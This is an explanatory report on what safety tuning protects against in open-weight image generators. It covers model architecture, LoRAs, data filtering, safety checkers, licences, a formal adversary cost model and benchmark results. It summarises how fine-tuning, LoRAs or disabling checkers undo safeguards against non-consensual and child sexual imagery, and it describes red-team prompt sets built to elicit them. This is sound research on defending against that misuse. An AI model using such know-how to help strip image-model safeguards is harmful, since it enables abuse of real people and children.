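# What safety tuning of open-weight image generators protects against

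## How open image generators are released, modified and safeguarded

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download it, run it on a private computer and change it. Open-weight generators reached a wide public in August 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1. Designers, advertisers and hobbyists use them, and so do people who make sexual images of classmates, celebrities and children. Developers have responded with safeguards that range from cleaning the training data to adding licence clauses. These safeguards vary widely in how effective they remain once other people have downloaded the weights.

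### From prompt to picture

Most open generators are diffusion models. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, give the principle: training adds noise to pictures, and the model learns to reverse the process under the guidance of a text. In a common variant, rectified flow, the developer mixes a training picture x with random noise ε in some proportion t between 0 and 1:

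x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the picture's caption, and predicts ε − x, the direction from picture to noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction over a very large number of captioned pictures. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise at t = 1 and steps backwards along the predicted direction until t reaches 0. In the speed tests published with Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the model's base version took 50 steps per picture and a faster version took 16.

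The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an image generator with three components. A text encoder, here a language model of 7 billion parameters that can also read images, turns the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. An autoencoder compresses pictures, turning an image 1,328 pixels square into a grid of 166 by 166 cells, and expands the finished grid back into pixels. Between the two, an image-generating network with 20 billion parameters does the denoising. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, observed that the first few denoising steps already fix the layout of the scene, and that in the older network design they studied, particular layers tie words to regions of the image.

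The split between encoder and image network matters for safety because filtering the training images usually leaves the encoder unchanged. Developers usually take the encoder from an existing model. Qwen-Image keeps its encoder's weights frozen, and FLUX.2, according to a University of Virginia guide, uses the language model Mistral Small where earlier generators used a simpler encoder, CLIP. If a developer removes every nude from the image data, the encoder can still represent the word "nude", but the image network will have learned little about how to depict one.

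Most of the image generators that people download and modify in large numbers are still diffusion models, but other designs exist. Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image, released for research use in November 2026, builds a picture piece by piece, the way a language model writes a sentence (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*).

### Weights, checkpoints and LoRAs

With a closed model, every request passes through the developer, who can refuse it, log it or ban the user. Developers lose this control when they release the weights for download. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that users can then switch off any safety tool outside the model and retrain the model itself, while nobody can monitor use centrally and no developer can recall the copies. A developer that finds a flaw in an open model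 can publish a better version but can't make people switch to it, whereas a flaw in a closed model can be patched quickly.

A developer releases a general-purpose generator, called the base model. Others adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of images. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a user who wants better pictures of livestock and trains on photographs of cows. If the user saves all the altered weights, they form a new checkpoint, a file of many gigabytes that works without the original. Community members also blend checkpoints by averaging their weights, so a popular one may derive from a long and poorly documented series of earlier checkpoints.

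LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is much lighter. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small add-on. Suppose one layer of the network contains a matrix W with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, about 9.4 million numbers. The LoRA holds two thin matrices, B with 3,072 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 3,072 columns, together about 98,000 numbers, or 1 percent as many. When the user loads the add-on, the software computes with

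W + s·BA

in place of W, where s is a strength that the user sets. Several LoRAs can run at once, say one for a drawing style and one for a face. Each one fits the base model on which its maker trained it and close relatives of that model, which is why the choice of base model shapes everything that the community builds afterwards.

According to Hawkins and colleagues, making a LoRA of a particular person requires a minimum of about 20 images, 15 minutes and a high-end consumer graphics card. For some purposes, newer models can work without a LoRA because they can edit images as well as generate them. FLUX 3 Image Klein, for example, accepts up to ten reference images along with the prompt.

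### Four kinds of sexual image

Developers and researchers often sort images with the label NSFW ("not safe for work"), which covers all sexual and graphic content. The label includes four kinds of content that have different victims and need different remedies.

Legal adult content shows fictional adults or real adults who consented to being depicted. Most NSFW material is of this kind, and many people who modify image models want to generate only that.

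Users who type innocent prompts need protection from sexual output they did not ask for. Hawkins and colleagues cite research which found that generators sexualise people who look female more often than people who look male, and they suggest sexual images in the training data as a possible cause.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of real people made without their consent. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports tests of the company's models in which human labelers judged potential NCII by factors including whether the person was undressed and whether anyone could still identify them from the prompt, the uploaded photograph or general knowledge. An image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so a program that detects nudity will treat a consenting model and a classmate who never agreed alike.

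AI CSAM is child sexual abuse material made wholly or partly with AI. The labelers in the same tests identified it by apparent age, nudity anywhere in the frame and other sexual or abusive features. The category applies regardless of consent or whether the child exists.

Mixing up deepfakes and sexually explicit content distorts the statistics in both directions. Hawkins and colleagues labelled "deepfake" and "sexually explicit" model variants separately, since a variant can be either, both or neither. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) had to use NSFW video in general as a proxy for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and they state this assumption. The proxy may be a fair guide to which models abusers prefer, but it is a poor guide to how much abuse there is.

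### The safeguards and who can remove them

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What someone holding the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | In gaps in what the network learned | Cannot switch it off, but can train missing content back in |
| Safety tuning | In the weights | Can weaken or reverse it with further training |
| Safety checker | In a separate program beside the model | Can leave it out |
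| Licence terms | In a legal document | Can ignore them and risk a claim |

A safeguard may improve default safety, meaning how rarely the model produces harmful output for someone who uses it as supplied and is not seeking such output. It may also improve adversarial robustness, meaning how much effort someone who wants harmful output needs to get it. Casual misusers will use only what is easy to find and run, while determined adversaries will modify models or switch tools.

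The first safeguard is **training-data filtering**. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset built from collections of web images, excluded 1.29 million images that were missing from a vetted re-release of one source. It then excluded another 1.19 million that at least one of three NSFW classifiers had flagged. Together, the filters removed 2.1 percent of the images and left 118.6 million. A manual check of the nearest neighbours of some known NSFW pictures found no more NSFW images, but the check was small relative to the dataset, and the paper acknowledges that no filter guarantees full coverage.

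Filtering the training data leaves no component to delete, so it is the hardest of the four safeguards to reverse by accident or in a few clicks. It is less certain how much filtering prevents a model from generating. Black Forest Labs notes that a model can combine lawful features into an unlawful whole, so a network with no abuse images in its training data may still have learned the features needed to produce them. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence, most of it from language models, as showing that filtering lasts when it removes an entire field of technical knowledge, and lasts less well when it targets a simple tendency. Nudity does not fit neatly into either category, because it is a visual subject that can be left out but is also closely tied to ordinary anatomy, which every good image model has to learn.

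**Safety tuning** changes the weights after the main training. Its narrowest form, often called concept erasure, targets a single idea. One widely used recipe keeps a frozen copy of the original network and trains a second copy until its prediction for the unwanted word matches the frozen copy's prediction for a neutral prompt. The tuned network still receives the word but responds as it would to the neutral prompt. Broader tuning covers many prompts and, in editing models, uploaded photographs. Black Forest Labs describes several rounds of it, aimed at requests to undress someone, make a person look younger or splice several people into one scene.

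Because the protection is in the model's weights, it is included in every copy and works even for users who don't know about it. But anyone who can train the model can also alter the protection. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them laborious.

**The safety checker** is a separate program that inspects the prompt, the finished picture or both. Stable Diffusion 1 came with one that blurred images it classified as NSFW, but it missed some even when it was running. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of images from the model's public chat server, reports NSFW pictures that had passed both the filter and the human moderators. Other detectors wrongly flag acceptable pictures. In a manual check of *DiffusionDB*'s own image classifier, only about 32 percent of the pictures it flagged were NSFW.

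A developer can enforce a strict checker on its own servers. The model card for the editing model FLUX.1 Kontext, as reproduced by NVIDIA, states that business customers of the hosted version cannot adjust or remove the filters for NCII and AI CSAM. The downloadable version also comes with filters, but the person running the model decides whether to use them. Casper and colleagues call disabling such tools "trivial", and no other source disputes this. A checker on a private computer therefore protects its owner from generating unwanted images by accident, but it stops almost nobody who wants to turn it off.

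Some developers use **licence terms** to try to close that gap. The non-commercial licence for a larger FLUX.2 model from Black Forest Labs requires users either to run content filters or to have outputs reviewed. The licence for Krea 2, another open generator, requires anyone who deploys it to take "reasonable and appropriate" filtering measures, and Krea names several products that would meet this requirement. Other licences have no such requirements. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, lets users do more or less as they like. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, the model card for a small generator under that licence, rules out NCII and the exploitation of minors but adds that nothing in the card restricts the licence.

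Kamachee and colleagues regard usage terms on open weights as effectively unenforceable, while Black Forest Labs describes its own as enforceable. Both are probably right, but about different users. A company that runs a public app is identifiable and has assets, so it will take a legal threat from the developer seriously, whereas someone using a downloaded model in private has no reason to worry about one.

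### From developer to user

Models reach most people through several intermediaries. Kamachee and colleagues describe how a developer releases a base model, hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai distribute it, modifiers download it and make specialised variants, and app builders put those variants behind a simple interface for users with no technical skill. Modifiers also upload their variants to the same platforms, where others modify them again. Anyone with moderate skill can download a model and use it without an app.

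Each safeguard falls to a particular party in this chain. Only the base developer can filter the original training data, and it normally does the safety tuning as well. Platforms can refuse or delete a LoRA built to depict a real person, whatever base model it uses. App builders control the checker, and NVIDIA, which also distributes a small FLUX.2 model, tells users to add their own content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls. Black Forest Labs says it watches the developer community for abuse and sends takedown requests to sites and services that misuse its models.

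A few developers and platforms supply the many people who modify image generators and the far larger public that uses them, which is why Kamachee and colleagues call developers and platforms the critical bottlenecks. Their argument is strong for material that circulates openly, but weaker for files that people already have or share privately.

### The main model families, 2022 to 2026

Closed and open releases could first be compared in 2022. In April the American company OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 behind its own interface. The company filtered the training data, prompts and outputs, and suspended suspicious users. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make NCII of individuals, although researchers did get some NSFW images out of it. Stable Diffusion 1 followed in August with open weights. Its licence, beta testing and NSFW classifier were not substantial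 barriers. Its training data came from LAION-5B, a loosely curated web collection that contained a lot of pornography and some child abuse material. Within weeks, a fine-tuning method called DreamBooth let users teach such a model a specific face from three to five photographs. Stability AI filtered the training data of Stable Diffusion 2 for sexual content, but many users stayed with the older model.

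Black Forest Labs, a German company whose team had worked on Stable Diffusion, launched in August 2024 with FLUX.1, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Tencent, then became its main open-weight rivals. Alibaba released Qwen-Image in August 2025 and the much smaller *Z-Image* (2025) that November. Z-Image has 6 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for FLUX.2 and 80 billion for Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0. More people can use a model that small because it can run on a good home computer.

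By late 2026, the leading open image generators were small models. Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1 on 20 September. It has 7 billion parameters and can both generate and edit images (TechNode, *Alibaba's Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing*, 2026), but it drops its predecessor's permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Cornelißen, *Modell-News*, 2026). Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Image Klein followed on 15 October. It has 5.6 billion parameters and runs on consumer graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. In the company's own evaluations, it ranked first among open models for both generating and editing, ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1 in both tasks and of the 12.9-billion-parameter Krea 2, which cannot edit, in generating. The company supplies a base checkpoint for fine-tuning and supported LoRA training from the first day. It offers access to its newer FLUX 3.1 Image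 through its servers and licenses the weights to businesses (Black Forest Labs, *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026).

Developers' safety disclosures vary more than their models do. The Qwen (2025) model card for Qwen-Image has no safety section, but the technical report describes an early stage of data preparation that removed sexual, violent and otherwise offensive images. The Z-Image report mentions NSFW scores as one filter among many, and *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), on another open model, has a single sentence about safety. The H3 Image card from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has headings for architecture, downloads and licence but none for safety. A developer may take safety measures without mentioning them on the model card, as Qwen did, but such a card gives outsiders nothing to check.

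Black Forest Labs discloses the most, but it discloses more about some models than others. Its card for the small FLUX.2 model describes filtering the training data with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery online. The card then describes rounds of safety tuning, outside testing, optional filters and watermarking code. Less is public about FLUX 3. The company's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a form that European Union law requires, calls the company's images "safety-filtered" and describes the removal of illegal content in one general sentence, with a link to the company's policy.

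Black Forest Labs also hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test FLUX.2 models and rival open models with nearly 4,000 prompts designed to extract NCII or AI CSAM. The FLUX.2 models showed less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as the rivals, and safety tuning had cut the number by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier checkpoints. The company filters its data before training, so filtering alone had evidently left many vulnerabilities for tuning to remove. Black Forest Labs had an interest in the results, but differences this large are hard to attribute to labelling choices alone. The tests cover attacks that use text and image prompts without changing the model's weights. The company acknowledges that it could not directly measure how well the safeguards withstand fine-tuning or LoRAs, and says only that it expects its models to be harder to subvert than others.

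## Theory: protecting ordinary users and stopping adversaries are different goals

Safety tuning can largely protect ordinary users from unwanted images while doing little to protect the people whom adversaries target. Suppose tuning removes 95 percent of a model's harmful output. A person who makes birthday cards with the model may never see an unwanted nude again. A person who wants sexual pictures of a colleague will need more attempts, but each attempt takes only seconds.

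Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar make the same distinction for chatbots in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They argue that training on human feedback largely stopped toxic text from reaching people who had not asked for it, which made mass-market chatbots possible. They call such training "pointless" against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget, because that person can fine-tune an open model or pay someone else to do it. Their argument applies more strongly to open image generators, whose developers cannot see or refuse requests after release.

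### Four users and what would count as success

Ordinary users run the model as supplied and want nothing harmful. A safeguard works for them if unwanted sexual or violent images are rare and the images they ask for are no worse. They are hardly affected if a contorted prompt can defeat the safeguard, since they will never type one.

The app builder, who might run a greeting-card site, inherits the model's defaults. A safeguard for this builder has to keep the failure rate low across all customers' requests, because with many requests even a low rate produces regular complaints. It also has to survive whatever fine-tuning the builder does for ordinary commercial reasons. Someone who builds an undressing app, by contrast, is a determined adversary who sells to casual misusers.

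A safeguard succeeds against casual misusers if they give up or never find a tool that works. Even a breakable safeguard is enough if getting around it takes more effort than they are willing to make.

A safeguard stops a determined adversary only if getting around it takes more time, money or skill than that person is able or willing to put in. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, warn against judging this by the limits of an average user. People who seek AI CSAM already break the law and use sophisticated means to trade illegal material. They may share the cost of computing power and may consider several days of image generation less risky than obtaining real abuse images.

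Casual misuse is harder to prevent with images than with text, because casual misusers can benefit from the work of determined ones. Narayanan and colleagues are reassured that regular people use products, whose makers can scan for suspicious requests and lock the risky settings. Their example is a teenager who uses a chatbot to harass someone. But a teenager who wants a fake nude can use a "nudifier" app. Kamachee and colleagues count dozens of these apps, which produce NCII within minutes and whose makers have no reason to add defences.

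### A game for measuring difficulty

Creţu and colleagues give the adversary's side of the problem a mathematical form. They borrow from cryptography, where researchers define a game between an attacker and a developer and call a system insecure if the attacker wins with more than a negligible probability. Their game has four steps:

1. The adversary applies some procedure T to the model M, which gives a new model M′ = T(M). Leaving the model unchanged counts as a procedure.
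2. The adversary draws a prompt p and starting noise z from a chosen prompting strategy.
3. The new model turns them into an image, x = M′(p, z).
4. A labelling function L lists the image's relevant properties. The adversary wins if they match the properties that he or she wanted.

In the simplest version, L only separates AI CSAM from everything else. Real offenders may also want a realistic photograph, a particular age, or the face of a particular child. L then has to check each of these, and the adversary wins less often. Creţu and colleagues found that human raters did not always agree even on whether a picture showed a child, so they doubt that a developer could ever prove the total absence of AI CSAM. They propose the more practical aim of stopping a model from producing images that offenders would find useful.

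Let r be the probability that one attempt wins. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one win in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The number of attempts that an adversary needs in order to succeed with probability α is then

Q_α = the smallest n for which 1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ α

Write t1 for the time it takes to adapt the model, and t2 for the time it takes to generate one image and check it. The model is secure against this adversary if

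t1 + t2·Q_α ≥ t_max

where t_max is a period that the developer considers long enough. Creţu and colleagues suggest 20 years as an example.

With a closed model, the adversary usually cannot change the weights, so there is no adaptation, t1 is zero, and the defence depends entirely on a very large Q_α. At five seconds per image, 20 years allows about 126 million attempts. For an adversary who wants 95 percent certainty to need that long, r would have to be below roughly one in 42 million. The developer can also slow down requests and ban accounts, although Creţu and colleagues point out that one person can open several accounts. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, which gives customers a limited choice of T.

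With an open model, the adversary can choose any T. If a short round of fine-tuning restores the missing ability, r becomes high and Q_α falls to a small number, no matter how rarely the published model produced harmful output. The defence then depends on t1. Creţu and colleagues say t1 should be close to t_max, so that adapting the model takes about as much effort as training one from scratch. Current models fall far short of this. In their experiments, which used a harmless stand-in for abuse images, fine-tuning took 16 minutes on one graphics card, and teaching the model a specific child's face took 36 minutes.

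Most people don't have to spend those 16 minutes, because modifiers share their adapted models. After one person has done the work, t1 for everyone else is the time it takes to find and download a file.

The formula works better for exposing a weak defence than for certifying a strong one. Nobody can try every prompt with every pattern of noise and every way of altering the weights, so a developer can estimate r only for the strategies it has thought to test. If a company tries 4,000 prompts, about as many as Cinder used in its tests for Black Forest Labs, and none of them works, it can be 95 percent confident that r is below about 3 in 4,000 for prompts of that kind. But an adversary with a success rate just under that limit would still have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding within 4,000 attempts, which would take less than six hours at five seconds each.

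### One improvement, four results

An example with invented numbers shows how far the users' interests diverge. Suppose an untuned model gives an ordinary user an unwanted sexual image 2 percent of the time, and gives someone seeking abusive images a usable result 50 percent of the time. Safety tuning cuts both rates twentyfold, to 0.1 percent and 2.5 percent. Each image takes five seconds to generate.

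| User | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user who makes 20 images | 33% chance of at least one unwanted image | 2% chance |
| App builder whose customers make 100,000 images a day | 2,000 unwanted images a day | 100 a day |
| Casual misuser who gives up after 10 attempts | 99.9% chance of success | 22% chance |
| Determined adversary who wants 95% certainty | 5 attempts, or 25 seconds | 119 attempts, or about 10 minutes |

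The tuning makes a real difference in the first three rows of the table, but it delays the determined adversary by only ten minutes. Ordinary users will probably never notice a problem. App builders still need a safety checker, but it has far less to catch. More than three-quarters of casual misusers fail to get the images they wanted, which matters a great deal to the people whose photographs they meant to use.

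All these effects come from the same twentyfold cut. When r is small, an adversary who wants to be 95 percent certain of success needs about 3/r attempts, so the waiting time grows roughly in proportion to the improvement, but it starts near zero. The adversary can also discard every failed image and keep the one that worked, while a single bad image is enough to harm an ordinary user.

A casual misuser's success depends heavily on how long they keep trying, and with these numbers, only a few minutes of effort separate them from a determined misuser. Someone who makes 100 attempts, which takes a little over eight minutes, succeeds 92 percent of the time even after the tuning.

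Better safety tuning would delay the determined adversary longer, but only up to a point. If it cut the success rate two-hundredfold, prompting alone would take 1,197 attempts, or about 100 minutes. But anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model instead. If that takes 16 minutes, as it did for Creţu and colleagues, and restores the original success rate, the adversary can finish in under 17 minutes. Fine-tuning becomes quicker than prompting once safety tuning has cut the success rate about thirty-three-fold. Further cuts wouldn't delay the adversary any longer, but they would still benefit ordinary users and app builders.

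In real models, unlike in the example, the two rates need not fall together. A developer could tune away accidental nudity and leave deliberate requests almost unaffected, or the reverse, so a test of one rate is poor evidence about the other. Attempts also aren't independent, because adversaries learn from their failures and share the prompts that work, so the formula probably overstates the effort they need. Averages can mislead about ordinary users too. Generators sexualise people who look female more often, so a user who mostly makes portraits of women may face a much higher rate than one who makes landscapes.

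### Other models as substitutes

So far the adversary has had only one model to work with. In reality, he or she can use any model that is still available for download, and will look for the cheapest:

cost = the minimum, over all available models, of t1 + t2·Q_α

Adding a well-protected model to the list cannot raise this minimum. If an adversary can get a suitable image from an old model without safeguards in one minute, adding a new model that would take 20 years to break doesn't change that. Narayanan and colleagues argue similarly that the open language models already released are more than sufficient for scams and disinformation, because the people behind these don't need the most advanced systems. Kamachee and colleagues reject this reasoning, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument.

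The argument is valid, but the minimum covers only models that can produce what the adversary wants. Someone who will accept any crude fake can use almost any model published since 2022. Someone who wants a convincing picture that keeps a real person's face, or that follows a complicated description, has fewer models to choose from, and the older ones may almost never succeed. A safeguard on the newest model makes the task harder for that person until another developer releases an equally good model without one. That may not take long. In the autumn of 2026, Alibaba and Black Forest Labs released leading open generators less than four weeks apart.

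How a safeguarded release affects adversaries also depends on the alternative. It does nothing to hinder them compared with no release at all, and may help them a little. But it avoids giving them the better images they could get for the same effort if the model were released without safeguards. This second comparison is the relevant one for developers who have already decided to publish, because they are choosing between a protected and an unprotected version.

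Some people won't switch models even when switching would be easy. An app's customers use whichever model its builder chose. A casual misuser may not know that older models exist, or may not want to install one. LoRAs also tie their users to a particular base model. But this can work against safety too, because people who have collected add-ons for an unprotected model have a reason to stay with it.

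### Friction, teenagers and online piracy

In response to the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, Kamachee and colleagues say that safeguards can reduce harm without stopping everyone. They note that a substantial share of the people who make NCII are teenagers, and that small obstacles may deter them. They expect safeguards to prevent accidents and unsophisticated misuse, keep abusive tools out of the mainstream, and help lawmakers target people who deliberately remove protections. They also argue that early releases shape a community's habits, so a careless release can do damage for years.

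The paper is about video, where capable open models were still new in 2025 and adversaries had few alternatives. The reply is harder to defend for still images, because unprotected models have circulated since 2022.

The point about teenagers is persuasive for anyone who would have to run a model at home, but weaker for a teenager who follows a link to a nudifier app, because the app's builder has already gotten around the safeguards. Safety tuning can hinder that teenager only indirectly, by making a good model harder or more expensive for the builder to obtain.

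Their example of early influence, the LAION-5B dataset, supports both sides. The dataset appeared in March 2022, but researchers did not find the child abuse material in it until December 2023, and its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained widely used models on the original, and people still use those models. This is good evidence both that early choices matter and that a later, cleaner release doesn't displace earlier ones.

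Kamachee and colleagues use online piracy as an example of the measured effects of obstacles. Determined people can always find pirated films and books, yet legal sales rise when pirated copies become harder to find. Kamachee and colleagues cite an increase of 11 to 14 percent after pirate links were removed from search results. Their source, a policy memo from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gives one such figure, a rise of more than 14 percent in e-book sales when some of the links to pirated copies disappeared. The estimate comes from *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers, 2016), which attributes most of the increase to a fall in casual infringement and less of it to a fall in professional piracy. This is what one would expect if obstacles mainly deter people with little determination.

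Sivan, Smith and Telang, in *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, tested the effect of search results in a randomised experiment. Participants chose a film they wanted to see and looked for it with the researchers' own search engine. When the engine showed ordinary results, 80 percent obtained the film legally. When it removed the pirate links from the first page and put legal ones at the top, 94.4 percent did. Pirate links remained on later pages, but few people went that far. The change also affected participants whose first search showed they wanted a pirated copy. Each participant received a $20 card that they could use to pay for the film, which makes the absolute percentages unreliable. However, every group received the card, and a later version that paid people $1.50 gave consistent results.

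The closest parallel to a safer model release is the blocking of pirate websites. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examined three occasions when British courts ordered internet providers to block pirate sites. The blocks removed no films from the internet and were easy to get around. The study compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users and non-users, because a block should affect heavy users most.

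In 2012 the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, then the most popular pirate site in the country. Its users moved to other pirate sites or to services that disguise a user's location, and the study found no lasting rise in legal viewing. In 2013 the providers blocked 19 more sites, and affected users visited sites that store pirated files less often, though not sites for sharing files between users. In 2014, after a block on another 53 sites, people also used the remaining pirate sites less. Across the 2013 and 2014 blocks, affected users increased their use of paid streaming by 7 to 12 percent. Danaher and colleagues explain the difference from 2012 by the effort of finding and learning to use an unfamiliar site. Most users already know an alternative when one site is blocked, but many don't know one that is still open after dozens are blocked.

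Film companies have an interest in such findings. An earlier draft, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018), *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, discloses that the university initiative behind the research receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, and states that the funder had no oversight or editorial control. The funder would not have hoped to see the 2012 block fail, and Danaher and colleagues cite two independent studies from other countries where action against a single site also failed.

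The piracy research therefore only partly supports Kamachee and colleagues' argument. It shows that imperfect obstacles can change what people do. But one developer who publishes one safer model is in a weaker position than the British courts were in 2012. The courts made an existing source harder to reach, which the developer does not do, and even that only moved people to other sources. The later blocks are comparable to action by most developers and hosting platforms at about the same time.

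The analogy is also weak because anti-piracy measures push people towards a legal version of the same film, and no legal version exists of a sexual picture of a classmate who never agreed to it. Some people who meet an obstacle may settle for legal adult content or lose interest, and others may try harder because nothing else will do. We cannot learn from studies of film sales how many would do each. The studies also provide little evidence about determined adversaries, who were probably a small part of the audience for pirated films but are a large part of the concern about AI CSAM.

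People who pirate films also have to search again for each new film and find a replacement for each blocked site. Someone who has downloaded an image model can use it offline for as long as the computer works, whatever obstacles are introduced later. This kind of friction therefore mostly affects people who don't yet have a working tool, including teenagers in each new year group.

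## Laboratory tests: what ordinary users gain, and whether it survives customisation

Most laboratory tests of safety tuning use prompts for harmful images, which ordinary users rarely request. The few tests that use harmless prompts suggest that tuning greatly helped users of early Stable Diffusion models, and that it has less to improve in models trained on cleaner pictures. But many people fine-tune a model on their own pictures, and this can bring back suppressed nudity even if every new picture is harmless.

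### Harmless prompts

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a set of "clean" prompts, ordinary sentences about what people do. A program that detects exposed body parts flagged 14 percent of the resulting pictures. After the researchers used ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), a form of concept erasure, to suppress nudity, the rate fell to 1 percent, or to 2 percent when they stored the safety tuning in a LoRA instead of changing all the weights. At these rates, someone who makes 20 pictures of people has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one flagged picture from the untuned model, and an 18 percent chance with the fully tuned one.

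The size of this gain seems to depend on the data the model was first trained on. For *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same small image generator seven times, on datasets that varied in size and contained from 0 to 9.6 percent unsafe pictures. They then gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts designed to elicit nine kinds of harmful content, including nudity, violence, hate and self-harm. On the harmless prompts, a classifier flagged between 0.5 and 1.5 percent of the pictures as unsafe, whatever the training data, and the researchers attributed even these to classifier errors. On the harmful prompts, the rate ranged from 18 percent for the model with no unsafe training pictures to 29 percent for the one with the most.

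These results conflict less than they appear to. Stable Diffusion 1 had learned from the pornography in LAION-5B, whereas Friedrich and colleagues trained on pictures from other image generators, and their classifier flagged only 1.2 percent of the original collection. The two teams also used different prompts and detectors. If a model rarely produces accidental nudity, safety tuning has little to remove, and a test with 1,000 harmless prompts is too small to show the benefit, since a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 percent would be a difference of four pictures.

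In this experiment, cleaner training data made no visible difference to ordinary users but made harmful requests somewhat less successful. This is the opposite of what one might expect from a measure that is easily described as protecting ordinary users.

There is less evidence on whether image generators sexualise women when the prompt doesn't ask for it. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), a study of beauty standards in generated pictures, complicates the finding cited by Hawkins and colleagues that generators sexualise people who look female more often. Negatively worded prompts led to higher NSFW ratings whatever the person's gender, and participants tended to rate women from neutral prompts as less sexualised. A prompt's wording may therefore matter as much as the gender of the person in it. Neither finding shows how often a plain request for a woman's portrait produces a nude,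 or whether safety tuning helps women as much as men.

### Prompts that ask for harmful images

The first widely used test set was I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Patrick Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 4,703 prompts from Lexica, a website where people shared prompts and pictures. Many of the prompts only hint at harmful content. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, 28 percent of the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from these prompts showed exposed body parts, compared with 7 percent for the ESD-tuned version.

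Later benchmarks use clearer requests and more categories. *T2ISafety*, by Li, Shi and colleagues, uses 1,787 sexual, hateful, humiliating, violent, illegal or disturbing prompts, selected from public collections of what people had typed into image generators. *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, contains 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, each rewritten to ask plainly for its harmful content. The table compares early Stable Diffusion models before and after various kinds of safety tuning.

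| Prompts | Harmful pictures without safety tuning | With safety tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless sentences about people (Kim and colleagues) | 14% | 1–2% |
| I2P (Kim and colleagues) | 28% | 7% |
| Sexual prompts from public collections (Li and colleagues) | 61% | 10–27% |
| Plain requests for explicit pornography (Zhang and colleagues) | 98% | 3–67% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the teams used different detectors, and Zhang and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if either of two pictures was harmful. Still, tuning clearly blocks open requests less reliably than hints, and results vary widely by method. The best of the six tuning methods in the last row let through about one explicit request in 30, and the worst two in three.

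Protection is weaker against violence than against sexual content. In tests by Li and colleagues, ESD raised the share of safe pictures from 39 to 73 percent for sexual prompts, but only from 43 to 46 percent for violent ones. Developers also appear to concentrate on nudity. PixArt, an open model, produced explicit pictures for 21 percent of the pornographic prompts in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, but produced the requested content for more than 90 percent of those about weapons and fighting. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), human raters judged 1,500 pictures from five open models and found harmful content in 89 percent of those for gory prompts and 48 percent of those for sexual ones.

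Newer models do worse on these tests. Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unsafe pictures rose over successive generations of models from 2022 to 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 1.4 complied with 79 percent of their prompts across all categories, and Stable Diffusion 3 with 92 percent. This comparison favours the older model because they kept only prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, another recent model. However, two other recent models that were not used to select the prompts also complied with around 90 percent.

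A likely reason is that newer models follow instructions better. They can draw a theft or a readable logo where an older model would produce a muddled image. The same skill helps people with harmless requests, because the model is more likely to draw only what they asked for. A rising failure rate on harmful prompts is therefore poor evidence that ordinary users are seeing more unwanted pictures.

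App builders can also rely on a safety checker. Zhang and colleagues blocked prompts using a list of forbidden words they had compiled for their own categories. This cut the success rate of requests for explicit pornography from 98 to 2 percent, slightly better than the best safety tuning. The list suited the test unusually well because the same team had written the prompts in plain language.

### Remapping harmful words

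Several safety methods change the text encoder. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, used one to stop models from writing insults and slurs inside pictures, for instance on a sign or a T-shirt. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, combines 437 offensive words with 218 prompt templates. The method has four steps:

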